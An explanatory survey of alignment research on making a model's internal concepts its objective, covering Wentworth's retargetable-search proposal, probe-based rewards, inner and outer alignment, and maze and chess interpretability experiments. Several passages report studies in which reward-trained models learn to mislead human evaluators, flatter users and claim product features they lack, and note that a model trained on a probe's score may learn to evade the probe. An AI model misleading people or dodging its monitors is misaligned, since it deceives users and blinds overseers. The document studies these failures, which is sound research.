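# Using a model's own concepts as its objective: retargeted search and probe-based rewards

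## What does it mean to make a model's own concept its goal?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and produces more text. Its behaviour depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which training sets. During training, the network forms internal concepts, which are patterns in its intermediate calculations that track some property of the world or of the text, such as whether a statement is true or a request is harmful. Researchers have proposed two ways to make such a concept the model's goal. Wentworth (2022), in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, proposed finding a problem-solving process inside the network and replacing that process's current goal with the concept. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, used a small classifier to read a concept and trained the model on the classifier's score. Both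 ideas come from interpretability, the study of what trained networks compute internally, and both respond to the fact that the behaviour people want from a model is often hard to specify and expensive to check.

### Prediction, then reward

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The tokens pass through a stack of layers, and each layer computes a long list of numbers for the input. These numbers are the model's activations. From the last layer's activations the model derives a probability for every token that could come next. In pretraining, the first phase, an algorithm adjusts the weights so that the token that did come next in the training text gets a higher probability. The probability of a whole passage is the product of these steps,

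P(x) = P(x₁) · P(x₂ | x₁) · P(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · …

and pretraining minimises the negative logarithm of that product over a vast body of text. Truth appears nowhere in the formula. But what people write depends on facts, on the writer's purpose and on what a reader has asked for, and a network that tracks those things predicts the text better. This is why Prasad and colleagues expect usable concepts inside it.

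A model trained only to predict text makes a poor assistant. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the later phases of training, Lambert (2025) prompts a model fresh from pretraining with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model continues with George W. Bush, then goes on to the governor of Florida, an executive order and a convention on plant varieties. A model that has gone through the later phases answers with Bush's name and the dates of his two terms, then stops.

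Developers get from one to the other in two steps. They first continue the prediction training on examples laid out as questions and answers. Then they train by reward, and here the vocabulary changes. The model now counts as a policy, a rule that gives each possible output y a probability for each prompt x. Sampling one complete output from the policy gives a rollout. A reward is a single number that rates the rollout, and the training algorithm, usually some form of policy gradient, makes outputs with above-average reward more likely. Lambert writes the usual objective as a trade-off:

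maximise the average of r(x, y) − β · KL(policy ‖ reference model)

The first term is the reward. The second, the KL penalty, lowers the objective as the policy's output probabilities move away from those of a reference model, normally the model as it was before this phase. A larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference model, which leaves the algorithm less room to increase the reward.

The result then depends on where r comes from. For a programming problem, developers can run the program and see whether it passes its tests. For most conversation no such test exists, so they collect human judgements of which of two answers is better and train a second network, the reward model, to predict them. Factual claims in a long answer fall between these two cases, because they are true or false but someone has to look them up. Prasad and colleagues point out that one rollout may contain several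 claims, each needing a search by a capable model or a person. These searches quickly become expensive at the volume needed for reward training.

### An example: convincing claims and supported claims

Suppose a model answers factual questions at length and earns more reward when a grader finds its claims more convincing. Its developers, though, want it to state only what it has reason to believe, meaning that something in the network's computation favours the claim over its false alternatives. The two goals often favour the same claims, since true claims tend to be easier to make convincing. But because the grader sees only the text, a confident falsehood that reads as well as a fact earns the same reward.

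Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured the gap by separating three quantities: whether an answer is correct, whether a human evaluator with limited time rates it correct, and the automatic reward that imitates this rating in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to pick one of two answers to a question about a long passage and argue for its choice. Human approval rose by 6.0 points with a reward model built for the task and by 9.4 points with one built from general chat preferences, while correctness barely changed. The model had become better at arguing, and with the task-specific reward, the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 41.0% before training to 65.1% after.

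Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show formally that the direction in which reward training shifts a model's agreement with the user depends on the covariance between endorsing the user's stated belief and the learned reward, taken over the answers the model gives before that training. If answers that endorse the belief earn more reward on average than the rest, optimisation pushes the model towards endorsement. A modest bias in the human judgements can be enough to create that gap in the learned reward.

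In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested an 8-billion-parameter Llama model before and after training for user satisfaction. The model acted as an assistant in a simulated shop, with product information that the buyer lacked. When that information didn't specify whether a product had a feature the buyer wanted, the model claimed that it did 20.9% of the time before training and 84.5% after. When the information showed that the feature was absent, the rate rose from 11.8% to 67.9%. The probabilities the model gave when asked about the same facts in multiple-choice questions did not worsen to match. They conclude that the model had mainly become less committed to reporting the truth, rather than confused about it. However, their measure of "internal belief" is an output probability, so the experiment does not show what the activations contain.

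A linear probe is a classifier that takes a weighted sum of a model's activations and returns a score for one concept. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) trained a probe to tell right answers from wrong ones and compared it with common scores based on the model's output probabilities, such as the probability of generating the answer or of calling it true when asked. The paper defines knowledge of a fact as the share of right–wrong answer pairs in which the right answer ranks higher, a definition that makes no claim about what a network "thinks". By this measure, the probe found on average 40% more knowledge in the activations of three open models than the output-based scores did, ranging from 14% more for Llama to 57% more for Gemma. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model had not produced it once in 1,000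 attempts.

A good deal of what looks like hidden knowledge is present in a model's output probabilities and lost only when the model outputs a single word. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked a very small model 1,200 times whether a conclusion followed from its premises. Half of the conclusions did, but the model answered yes every time. A probe on its activations reached an AUROC of 0.96. AUROC is the chance that a classifier scores a random positive case above a random negative one (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). The difference between the model's output scores for "yes" and "no" reached 0.89, and shifting the cut-off between the two words raised accuracy from 50% to 81% without access to the activations. In a model thirteen times larger, the probe's advantage shrank to 0.008.

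Either location works for the example, which only requires that a signal of falsity can exist somewhere in the computation while the finished text shows no sign of it. A given probe may not find that signal. Wen and colleagues took a probing method that had detected deliberately planted flaws almost perfectly (an AUROC of 99.3%) and tried it on the errors that their own reward training had made persuasive. It did no better than chance, though in some of those cases the model may have had no better answer to conceal.

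*Features as Rewards*, a plain-language account from Goodfire, where Prasad and colleagues work, lists some reasons why a network might carry such a signal but make little use of it. Much legitimate writing, especially fiction, requires making things up, so the model may not treat the task as factual recall. Earlier reward training may have favored fluent, confident answers. Or the computation that checks a fact may be only weakly connected to the part that produces the claim. No one has identified a main cause, and all of these could operate at once.

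### Two routes from a concept to an objective

If the network does carry a usable signal about its own claims, developers could try to make the system act on it. Retargeting does this by changing the network's internals. It assumes that the network contains a general-purpose search, a process that accepts many different goals as input and finds plans for them. In the example, that search might currently be looking for an answer that graders will find convincing. Developers would locate the search and the network's concept of a supported claim, then make that concept the goal, leaving the search itself intact. Wentworth describes the change as rewiring the search or setting its input state. Either way, besides the concept, developers need a search distinct enough to identify and a way to change whatever part of the network holds the goal.

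A probe-based reward depends on a much weaker assumption than the existence of a retargetable search. Developers train a probe to recognise supported claims, let the policy write, score each rollout with the probe, and give the training algorithm that score in place of the grader's verdict. Policy-gradient training uses only the score, so nobody has to know how the model plans, or whether it plans. To begin with, developers need only a readable concept, which experimenters can test for on any open model today. Once training starts, they also need the probe to keep tracking the concept while the policy changes in response to the score, which is harder to achieve.

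A concept can be a model's goal in two senses. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) distinguishes what a system is optimised to do from what, if anything, it optimises for. In the paper's example, people have optimised bottle caps to keep water in, but a cap runs no search and pursues no goal. Training on a probe-based reward optimises the model to satisfy the concept. Retargeting would make the concept what the model itself optimises for, which is possible only if the network contains a search to retarget.

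### Outer and inner alignment

The same paper gives the standard names for two ways training can miss its purpose. Outer alignment is the problem of choosing an objective that captures what people want. It has already failed in the example, because the developers want supported claims but reward convincing ones. Even a model that maximised the reward perfectly would misbehave.

Inner alignment is the problem of getting the trained system to pursue the chosen objective. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that earns reward for reaching doors in a maze, where every door in training happens to be red. An agent that seeks red things scores as well in training as one that seeks doors, but scores worse in a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors. The factual model could go wrong in the same way even if its reward were flawless. Suppose all the training questions concern well-documented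 subjects, on which the claims the model has reason to believe are also the claims that most sources repeat. A model that learned to repeat common claims would earn full reward, but would then repeat a popular error on a subject where its own activations favoured the correction. Hubinger and colleagues define the inner problem only for networks that run a search of their own, but later writers often use the term for any trained system whose behaviour generalises towards the wrong objective.

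Wentworth claims that retargeting eliminates the inner problem, because people set the search's goal directly instead of hoping that training instils it. He makes no such claim for the outer problem. Someone still has to choose the target, and he doubts that the method is robust enough to try on a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong target could be fatal. The choice looks easy in the factual example but much harder for the targets he has in mind, including human values and the user's intention.

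A probe-based reward addresses the outer alignment problem instead. It replaces a measure of how convincing the text is with one closer to what the developers want, which is an improvement if the probe is any good. Prasad and colleagues present it as an easy way to supervise behaviour that takes a lot of work to check. It doesn't specifically address the inner problem, because the model is still trained on the score as an ordinary reward, so the red-door ambiguity remains. It also doesn't fully solve the outer problem. Prasad and colleagues trained their probes on labels that another model assigned using web search, so a high score predicts that a fact-checker would accept the claim. The fact-checker would also accept a lucky guess that the model had no reason to believe.

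### Steering and monitoring

Interpretability researchers more often use concepts in two other ways, neither of which makes the concept an objective. One is steering, which adds a chosen direction to the activations while the model runs, to see or change what it does. The weights don't change, and the effect ends when the addition stops. Steering and retargeting might involve the same physical operation, since setting the input state of a search could also mean writing to the activations. But steering would amount to retargeting only if the activations it changed were the ones that specified what a search looks for. Adding a direction for "false" while the network processes a claim may alter how it treats that claim without changing the target of any search.

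Monitoring changes neither the model's weights nor its activations. A probe reads the activations of a trained model and flags certain outputs, and people or software decide what to do with them. A forum post, *Is Interpretability All We Need?* (2023), describes using a detector for villainous characters as a warning light. The user can ignore the light when the model is writing a superhero comic, but discards the text and starts again if the light comes on while the model is helping to plan a disarmament conference. The post presents this as a more modest proposal than retargeting, and likens it to generating several answers and keeping the best. Such filtering favours outputs that the detector passes, but it doesn't change the policy that produces them.

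Training on the probe's score removes that separation. A probe that wasn't used in training gives independent evidence about the model. Once its score has been used as the reward, if the probe stops detecting unsupported claims, the model may have stopped making them, or it may have learned to make them in a form the probe doesn't detect.

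## How would retargeting a learned search work?

Wentworth published the proposal, *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, in August 2022. He complained that designers of other alignment schemes tended to lay out something complicated and then add that it would work far better with great interpretability tools, so he tried to work out what people could do with such tools alone.

### The assumptions and the steps

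The proposal makes two assumptions about the network. The first is that "some version of the natural abstraction hypothesis holds" and that the network has an internal concept for a suitable target. Wentworth's candidates are human values, what the user intends, human mimicry (doing what a person would do) and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction from the people in charge). The second is that training has produced "a general-purpose (i.e. retargetable) internal search process", for the reasons Hubinger and colleagues gave for expecting networks to run searches of their own. If both hold, developers find the concept and the search, then make the concept the search's goal.

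The natural abstraction hypothesis, as Wentworth (2023) states it in *The Plan*, is that many kinds of minds trained or evolved in the same environment converge on basically the same internal concepts. His standard illustration, which he develops in *The Plan* (2025), is a box of gas. Every collision between molecules multiplies any uncertainty about their velocities, so after a short time only the total energy, the number of molecules and the volume of the box are of much help in predicting the gas. A human, an alien and a superintelligence would therefore all have to use those quantities.

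What a user wants is a very different kind of concept from the energy of a gas. A reader's comment on *The Plan* (2025) objects that love or humour may be natural concepts only for minds built like ours. A language model may still learn to track them, because the people who wrote its training text use them constantly. But a concept that is good enough to predict what people write about love could still produce bad results when used as a goal. Wentworth treats natural abstraction as the main obstacle. At the end of 2025, his plan still ended with retargeting the search, but nearly all his research went into the theory of which concepts should be shared and how to recognise them in a network.

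### What general-purpose search means

Wentworth counts a process as search if it accepts a fairly broad range of goals and returns a plan for each. It need not solve every possible problem, and gathering information or carrying out the plan doesn't count as part of it. He wrote a follow-up to clarify this because many readers took "search" to mean trying one candidate plan after another and throwing out the bad ones. A search doesn't have to list whole plans. For example, someone planning a trip to the grocery store doesn't run through all possible trips. They notice that their calendar is the tightest constraint, find a free hour, and pick whichever store is near where they will be.

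A*, a standard route-finding algorithm, is small enough to show exactly what retargeting would change. Take a grid of 49 cells, with both coordinates running from 0 to 6. The route starts at (0,0) and should end at (3,4), each step moves one cell up, down, left or right, and walls block some of the cells. For every cell it reaches, A* computes

total = steps taken so far + estimated steps remaining

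and it always continues from the cell with the lowest total. The estimate comes from an easier version of the problem in which the walls don't exist. Without walls, getting from (x, y) to a goal at (a, b) takes |a − x| + |b − y| steps, which from the start is 3 + 4 = 7. Walls can make the real route longer but never shorter, so the estimate is never too high, and this guarantees that A* finds a shortest route if there is one. Wentworth calls the trick of dropping constraints relaxation. His own maze example uses the straight-line distance, which here would be 5.

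If the goal moves to (6,0), the same rule gives 6 + 0 = 6, and only the values of a and b have changed in the program. This change affects every later decision. With the old goal, stepping to (1,0) or (0,1) gave a total of 7. With the new one, (1,0) has a total of 1 + 5 = 6 and (0,1) has 1 + 7 = 8, so the search heads right. Retargeting a network would be the same kind of edit, if the network has something that plays the role of a and b.

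A trained network might not use a search like this. Another program could store the best next move towards (3,4) for each of the 49 cells. It would reach (3,4) just as reliably and with less computation. But it has no a and b to overwrite, so anyone who wanted it to reach (6,0) would have to solve the new problem themselves and replace the entries. An observer who saw only trips to (3,4) could not tell the two programs apart. Whether trained networks are more like the search or the table is an empirical question.

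Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind, challenged Wentworth on intermediate cases in the discussion under *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*. Shah argued that the estimates that make A* fast are usually specific to one goal, so developers would have to change the estimates as well as the goal, and that it's unclear how they would do that. Suppose the program in the grid example stores its estimates as a fixed list computed for (3,4), and someone changes only the goal. The old estimates still favour cells near (3,4), so even with no walls, the search has to work through at least 39 of the 49 cells to reach (6,0), compared with 6 with the right estimates.

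Wentworth replied that relaxation produces a new estimate for any goal it is given, and that many useful shortcuts depend on the environment and very little on the goal. The rule |a − x| + |b − y| is one such shortcut, since it relies on each step covering one cell and works for any destination. Retargeting a planner whose shortcuts are all like this takes only one edit.

Another participant doubted that the best planners would look like that, citing the chess engine Stockfish, which combines search with heuristics for judging whether a move is likely to win. If its goal were instead to have as many pawns as possible at some point in the game, those heuristics would no longer help, its table of solved endgames would be useless, and finding replacements would probably take a separate learning process. One reply was that a retargeted system could pursue human values inefficiently and still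 do well enough, provided that people retarget all the relevant systems. That may be true, but the proposal would then depend on everyone accepting a loss of performance as well as on the technique itself, and nobody in the exchange could estimate the loss.

### Subproblems and the outermost call

A route from Los Angeles to Seattle probably passes through San Francisco or Sacramento, so it makes sense to plan the trip to one of those cities first. A retargetable search can do this by calling itself, which means running itself again, with Sacramento as the goal. This is known as recursion. Wentworth thinks recursion is part of the reason to expect retargetable search, since one compact procedure can then handle the whole problem and all its parts.

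Recursion also limits what developers should edit. Suppose a wall crosses the grid and the only way to (6,0) is through a door at (2,3). The search calls itself with (2,3) as the goal, gets a route to the door, and then plans the rest. If developers forced (6,0) onto every call, the call meant to find a route to the door would receive the original problem instead and split it in the same way, without end. The model that answers factual questions would have the same problem. To reach a well-supported answer, its search might need to call itself with smaller goals, such as recalling the date of a treaty or finding a clearer order for two sentences. Wentworth therefore wants to retarget only the outermost call, which sets the overall problem.

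He made this explicit in response to a question from Shah, who had two kinds of system in mind. In the first, the whole network is a search with a single built-in goal. Shah saw no reason why training would keep that goal replaceable, since shortcuts specific to it would be more efficient. In the second, the search is a subroutine, and another part of the network formulates goals and passes them to it. Wentworth said he meant roughly the second kind. Shah then asked what would happen to the part that normally chooses the goals. Perhaps developers would replace it with a hard-coded concept. Shah asked why, if the system could still function after that, training hadn't already done the same with the concept of reward.

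Wentworth answered that the edit should be made to the outermost call to the search. Much of what looks like choosing goals is the search dividing its problem into subproblems, which the edit leaves intact. Shah accepted this as a plausible design and saw no very strong reason why retargeting would fail on it. He was still unsure where the concepts would be in such a system, and he still expected real systems to rely mostly on skills tuned to their training domains and only a little on search.

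The answer applies to goals that arise inside the search, but less clearly to a component outside the search that supplies a new outermost goal for each situation. As evidence that people have a retargetable search, Wentworth lists jobs that one colleague did over a couple of years, including finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice, setting a website's moderation policies and shipping books abroad by Christmas. The colleague's planning was flexible enough for all of them, but something else had to supply the goal each time, which suggests that such a component matters. In a network that works this way, developers would also have to disconnect whatever writes the outermost goal, or it would overwrite theirs at the next prompt.

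### Choosing and writing the target

Wentworth thinks developers would more likely have to write the target in the network's "internal concept-language" than choose one concept from a list, as the three steps suggest. For example, the network may have no single pattern for "a claim that I have reason to believe", and developers might have to build one from its concepts of evidence, truth and its own output. He leaves it to experiment to determine which targets can be expressed this way, but guesses that user intention and human mimicry will be easier than human values.

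He also expects that developers would have to retarget the search regularly during training, even when it is only partly formed. If they waited until the end, they might have a capable system with the wrong goal before they made the first edit. But a half-trained network may not yet have a good version of the concept they want to target.

A more serious worry is a target that is slightly wrong. How much this matters depends on what "slightly" means, and *The Plan* (2023) contains a useful bound. Let U(x) be how good an outcome x really is, and V(x) the score that the search uses. Suppose V is within ε of U for every outcome the search could choose. If x̂ is the outcome with the highest V and x* is the one with the highest U, then

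U(x̂) ≥ V(x̂) − ε ≥ V(x*) − ε ≥ U(x*) − 2ε

If the search's target V is within ε of what we want, U, for every outcome, then the outcome it picks is at most 2ε worse than the best one available, however hard it searches. An approximate target is therefore fine if it is close everywhere, but dangerous if it is accurate in most places and badly wrong in a few. Wentworth's example is the Soviet nail factory whose planners counted nails and got masses of tiny, useless ones, then measured weight and got big, useless lumps of metal. A more powerful search can reach more outcomes, so it is more likely to reach one where V is high and U is not.

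This is why Wentworth is reluctant to try the method on a superintelligence and wants a target that fails gracefully. But he also wants the system to be competent enough to preserve the target concept's meaning when the system's basic picture of the world changes. The system should therefore be neither too capable nor too limited, and he doesn't say whether any level of capability satisfies both conditions.

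Shah also raised a practical objection: other alignment schemes can use poor interpretability tools, but retargeting can't. In debate, for example, two AI systems argue against each other in front of a judge. Even a debater who can only show which neurons are active could point out that its opponent is computing something about pathogens. Wentworth agreed that this was one of the two cruxes of their disagreement, along with whether the search exists. He argues that if his assumptions fail, many rival schemes suffer as well, and that a system without a retargetable search might not be very dangerous. Both claims are conjectures, and the second does little to reassure anyone worried about a model that misleads its users today.

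### Does the inner alignment problem disappear?

Wentworth leaves the outer alignment problem open but claims that retargeting "completely and totally eliminates the inner alignment problem". This is true in one respect, because developers who set the goal directly no longer depend on which goal training produces. The agent in the maze with red doors would seek doors because someone had set its search to "door".

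But someone also has to identify the concept correctly. If every door the network has seen was red, its internal pattern for "door" may respond partly to redness, and a search aimed at that pattern would again favor red things. The ambiguity has moved from the goal to the label people put on a concept. That is still progress, because before any search uses the label, people can test it directly by showing the network a blue door and checking whether the pattern responds. Wentworth denies that his proposal merely moves the hard part of the problem elsewhere. He seems about half right, since some of the difficulty does move, but to a place where it is easier to examine.

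The claim also holds only if the search determines behaviour. Shah pointed out that a network can't compare anywhere near 10¹⁰⁰ plans. It may consider ten, or a million, and choose the best, in which case the result depends mostly on how it generated those candidates. If that process still reflects the old goal, the search will choose the best of a bad set, even if its new goal is perfect. Wentworth, in a partial concession, expects most of the alignment work to be in specifying the problem, and possibly also in subgoals and heuristics, depending on how much of that the search handles automatically. Whatever it doesn't handle leaves part of the inner alignment problem unsolved after retargeting.

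It is also uncertain how long the new goal would last. Shah asked whether someone who could read and edit an adult human's brain could retarget that person, and expected not. Wentworth expected that they basically could, though the result would be someone who pursued one aim single-mindedly, unlike an ordinary person. The argument resumed years later in the comments on *The Plan* (2025). One participant thought that, after centuries of research, it might be possible to make a person work on a chosen maths problem for ten minutes, but that the person's own values are spread messily across the mind and would soon return. Another replied that people can ask themselves what they would do if they had completely different goals, and that the resulting plans are not much worse than those they make for their own goals. This participant concluded that planning ability must be easy to redirect, at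 least briefly. The two positions are compatible. Replacing a goal for ten minutes would be enough to show that a retargetable search exists, but eliminating the inner problem requires the replacement to last.

### Attaching a value to a concept

Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of future AI systems modelled on the human brain, pointed out that the idea also works if programmers build the search themselves. He considers model-based reinforcement learning, in which a system learns a world model that predicts what will happen and a value function that scores the plans it considers. The system favours plans with high scores. Because the programmers wrote the search, they would not need to find it in the trained weights. They would look for a concept in the world model and set its value by hand.

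*We have promising alignment plans with low taxes* (2023) reduces the procedure to two steps. Developers evoke a representation in the part of the system that learns, then set the weights that run from it to the part that evaluates. Byrnes himself had described the procedure in more detail earlier that year, as a plan for "mediocre alignment" with human flourishing as the target. Developers would first train the system until it had a basic understanding of the world, including the concept of human flourishing. They would then record which activations occur when, for example, a character in a video says the words "human flourishing". That pattern might represent the spoken phrase rather than the concept, so they would check when else it is active and what it connects to. Then they would give it a very high value, and perhaps set the value of everything else to zero.

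According to Byrnes, a system that values only one concept can still be motivated to do things like recharge its battery, because it evaluates whole thoughts, and the value of a thought is roughly a weighted average of the values of its parts. Suppose flourishing has a value of 1 and recharging a value of 0. The thought of recharging scores 0 by itself, but the thought of recharging in order to help people flourish later scores 0.5 if both parts have equal weight, so the system has a reason to recharge.

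He doubts that, in practice, a system with limited foresight could manage on such reasoning alone. He suggests letting the old values fade gradually while the learning algorithm assigns new ones to whatever proves useful for flourishing. He acknowledges that this is risky, because the program has no built-in distinction between ends and means, and a system that reflected on its values might come to prefer the means.

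A value placed on a concept is also vaguer than a goal such as reaching (6,0) on a grid, which specifies exactly which state counts as success. "Human flourishing", as a pattern in a world model, is a loose bundle of associations, and the system would favour plans according to how strongly they activate it. Byrnes says he doesn't know what such a system would end up doing, but that the result could plausibly be good.

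Byrnes lists several open problems. Developers have to choose which values to attach to which concepts. They also need to know how a concept will apply to cases it never covered before, which can arise because the system has learned something new or is considering an unusual plan. They have to get safely through the early period when the system hasn't yet learned the concepts they want it to value. And the interpretability has to work, which Byrnes expects to be especially hard for the system's own intentions. To find its concept of flourishing, people can show it examples and watch the activations. To find the pattern for "I am being sincerely helpful", they would have to catch the system being sincere, and a system that was helpful for strategic reasons would behave the same way. Among Wentworth's candidate targets, this difficulty affects corrigibility much more than user intention, because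 user intention concerns somebody else and people can illustrate it with examples.

Byrnes has since become less hopeful. In *My AGI safety research* (2025), his review of that year's work, he writes that plans of this type have "severe issues, which might or might not be solvable at all". He worries that developers would set the value once, then have to hope that the system still pursues something they would approve of much later, after it has kept learning and extended its concepts to unfamiliar situations. He is also uneasy about relying on a kind of motivation that no agent has ever had.

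## Do trained networks contain a search that can be retargeted?

Retargeting works only if training has produced a search that accepts different goals. Wentworth and Shah debated whether it does when there was little evidence either way. Their arguments are still useful because they determine what an experiment would have to show.

### Arguments for a general search

One argument for expecting trained networks to contain search is that they face varied tasks. A network with a single task can store whatever works for it, but as tasks become more varied, storing a solution for each one gets harder and a method for working out solutions as problems arrive becomes more valuable. *Searching for Search*, an essay written at the AI company Conjecture, argues that search can also be more compact than stored solutions. A book of good chess openings has to list every line of play, whereas a much shorter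 program could find many of the same moves by looking ahead. If training favours compact solutions, it may therefore favour search.

The range of jobs that Wentworth's colleague handled suggests that people have such a search. But Wentworth thinks most people "operate out of cache" most of the time, relying on stored habits, and that if pressed they are unsure what to point their search at. So a mind can contain a general search that controls rather little of its behaviour.

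The third argument is recursion. Even a network with one fixed goal needs a replaceable target if each subproblem has its own goal. *Searching for Search* adds that what a planner learns about constraints often carries over from one goal to another. For example, almost any long journey involves booking a flight and getting to the airport, so a planner that knows this can reuse the shortcut when the destination changes.

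### Arguments against

Shah considers the retargetable search hypothesis a very specific claim about how intelligence works, so he starts with a low probability for it. He finds the arguments for it too weak to raise that probability much. He also expects training to select strongly for efficiency, so he thinks proposing plans matters more than comparing them.

If the quality of proposed plans follows a normal distribution and the network can rank them perfectly, the best of 100 plans will on average be 2.5 standard deviations better than a typical one. The best of 10,000 will be about 3.9 better, so comparing a hundred times as many plans adds only 1.4 standard deviations. Comparison clearly helps, but a better source of proposals can easily matter more. One defender of retargeting accepted this and still expected general planning to appear, because a system facing an unfamiliar problem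 needs a source of good proposals, and planning how to explore is a good way to get them.

Another difficulty is that nearly all language models are transformers, which pass information through a fixed number of layers for each token. *Searching for Search* points out that a layer can't pass information back to itself, so a network that needs a procedure twice for one prediction has to learn it twice, in different layers. Recursion therefore takes more parameters than it would if the network could reuse a layer.

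The chess-engine objection, that heuristics for winning are useless for hoarding pawns, is stronger if heuristics multiply the speed of a search. The participant who raised it compared random sorting with quicksort, a standard sorting algorithm. Shuffling ten items until they are in order takes 3.6 million shuffles on average, while quicksort needs about 25 comparisons. If specialised heuristics help that much, a general method will be far slower, and training will tend to produce the specialised kind.

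Wentworth largely accepted that specialised methods perform better on particular tasks, but he replied that systems built from them won't be generally intelligent, and that generally intelligent systems will account for most of the extreme risk. The objector answered that general systems have specialities too. People are general, but they are much better at climbing mountains than at playing Go, and they build specialised tools for what they do badly. In the objector's view, an AI trained to manufacture semiconductors would probably acquire tools and shortcuts for that work, few of which would help if someone gave it human values as its goal. The retargeted AI might then be at a disadvantage against unmodified systems, like a team using an outdated machine-learning method against one using the modern method.

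The reply about generality fairly defends the claim that capable systems will contain some general search. It doesn't show that the search would still perform well with a new goal, which is what the objector doubted. Experiments have to test both whether such a search exists and whether it still performs well when its goal is changed.

### Four tests

Evidence for a retargetable search should show four things:

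- The network represents a goal, and experimenters can distinguish it from the plan for reaching that goal.
- Changing the representation changes behaviour in the direction of the new goal.
- Experimenters can insert many different goals, including some that training never rewarded.
- The network pursues an inserted goal about as competently as it pursued its own.

The distinction between goal and plan matters because editing a plan changes behaviour only while the edit lasts. The original goal remains and can produce the old plan again. Range matters because a network might have learned two goals and a switch between them, and flipping that switch would look like retargeting. Competence matters because a large enough change to the activations will alter almost any network's behaviour, often by breaking it.

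Like Wentworth's definition of search, the four tests don't require the network to list plans and compare them. A network that passed all four would be retargetable whether or not people called its internal process search.

The requirement for a represented goal is hard to check because, as *Searching for Search* stresses, nobody knows what form a goal would take in a learned search or how it would connect to the rest of the process. In a handwritten algorithm the goal has a known form, such as the destination's coordinates in A*. If experimenters look for a learned goal in the wrong form, they learn very little from finding nothing.

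### A maze network with a movable target

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) describes the experiment that most resembles retargeting, which is also one of the earliest. It studied a network that other researchers had trained to find cheese in randomly generated mazes. In the training mazes, the cheese was always in a 5 × 5 region at the top right. When the cheese was somewhere else, the network sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top right instead. Three distances, such as the number of steps to the cheese from the point where the two routes split, predicted whether the network would reach the cheese with 82.4% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that it would.

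About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 grids, called channels, each a rough map of the maze. In 11 of them, the high values tracked the cheese's position. To test whether these channels affected behaviour, Mini and colleagues replaced the channels' activations with ones recorded in another maze. The network's preferred move at the fork changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, compared with 11% when it was in the same place.

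They then picked a location and set the corresponding activation in one channel to 5.5, leaving the other 32,767 activations at that layer unchanged. The network often went to the chosen location and ignored the real cheese. To measure the effect, they removed the cheese, targeted each square in turn, and took the geometric mean of the network's move probabilities along the direct route. In 13 × 13 mazes, this averaged 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11.

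These figures are per-step probabilities, not success rates. If each step of a ten-step route had a probability of 0.695, the network would complete the route without a wrong turn only 2.6% of the time (0.695¹⁰), although it might still arrive after a detour. Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than any of the edits, which suggests that the network also tracks cheese in ways that Mini and colleagues hadn't found. The edits were less effective for squares far from the path to the top-right corner, where the network had learned to go during training.

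The network represents the location of its goal, and editing that representation partly redirects its behaviour. The evidence that it can be given a wide range of goals is more limited. Many of the target squares were outside the region where the network had earned its rewards, so they were new goals in that sense, but every target was a location. A map of where the cheese is has no obvious way to express a goal such as avoiding dead ends or visiting two squares in order. The network also reached edited targets less reliably than real cheese.

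It is also unclear whether the edit changed the network's goal or its information about where the cheese was. Mini and colleagues measured how the cheese changed the network's activations and subtracted that change. In most cases the network then behaved as if the cheese were hidden. The distinction hardly matters in a maze, because false information about the cheese's location sends the network to the new place just as a new goal would. It would matter a great deal for the model that answers factual questions, because making that model represent a falsehood as well supported is very different from making it seek well-supported claims.

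The experiment also does not show that the network searches. The mazes contain no loops, so only one direct route connects any two squares, and it is not known how the network finds that route.

### Look-ahead in chess

Chess provides better evidence of planning, but less evidence of a replaceable goal. Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess engine, combines a programmed search with a neural network that suggests moves. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) ran the network without the search to test whether it had learned to look ahead by itself. They used about 22,500 puzzles that the network solved and a weaker version didn't.

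Leela's network keeps separate activations for each square of the board. For each puzzle, Jenner and colleagues made a small change to the position, such as adding a piece, then copied activations from the changed position into the network's run on the original, one square at a time. Apart from the altered square and the destination of the immediate move, the only square that mattered much was the one the player would move to on the following turn, after the opponent's reply. Replacing that square's activations in one of the later layers reduced the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. A probe could identify that future move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on a copy of the network with random weights.

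They also found that one component in a late layer often carries this information from the square of the future move back to the square of the immediate one. Setting a single number in that component to zero reduced the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. Removing the other 4,095 numbers all at once had a much smaller effect.

Jenner and colleagues followed one line of play in each puzzle and didn't test whether the network compares several. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) extended the work and found evidence that the network considers alternatives. It could process information about positions up to seven moves ahead, but how it looked ahead varied greatly from one position to another.

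These experiments find a plan inside the network, but they don't isolate a representation of winning, and there may not be one. If every part of the network has adapted to the single aim of winning, that aim could be spread through all of its weights, as Shah would expect. Making the same look-ahead serve another aim, such as keeping pawns, would address the chess-engine objection directly, but neither paper attempts this.

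Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found that a network's look-ahead can still work when its final move is wrong, which is a further problem for retargeting. They applied the network's final move-choosing step to the activations of earlier layers to see which move each layer would have produced. In 8,648 difficult puzzles, some intermediate layer produced the winning move but the final output didn't. In these puzzles, a probe could still read the future move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in puzzles that the network solved, and interfering with the look-ahead still made the correct move less likely.

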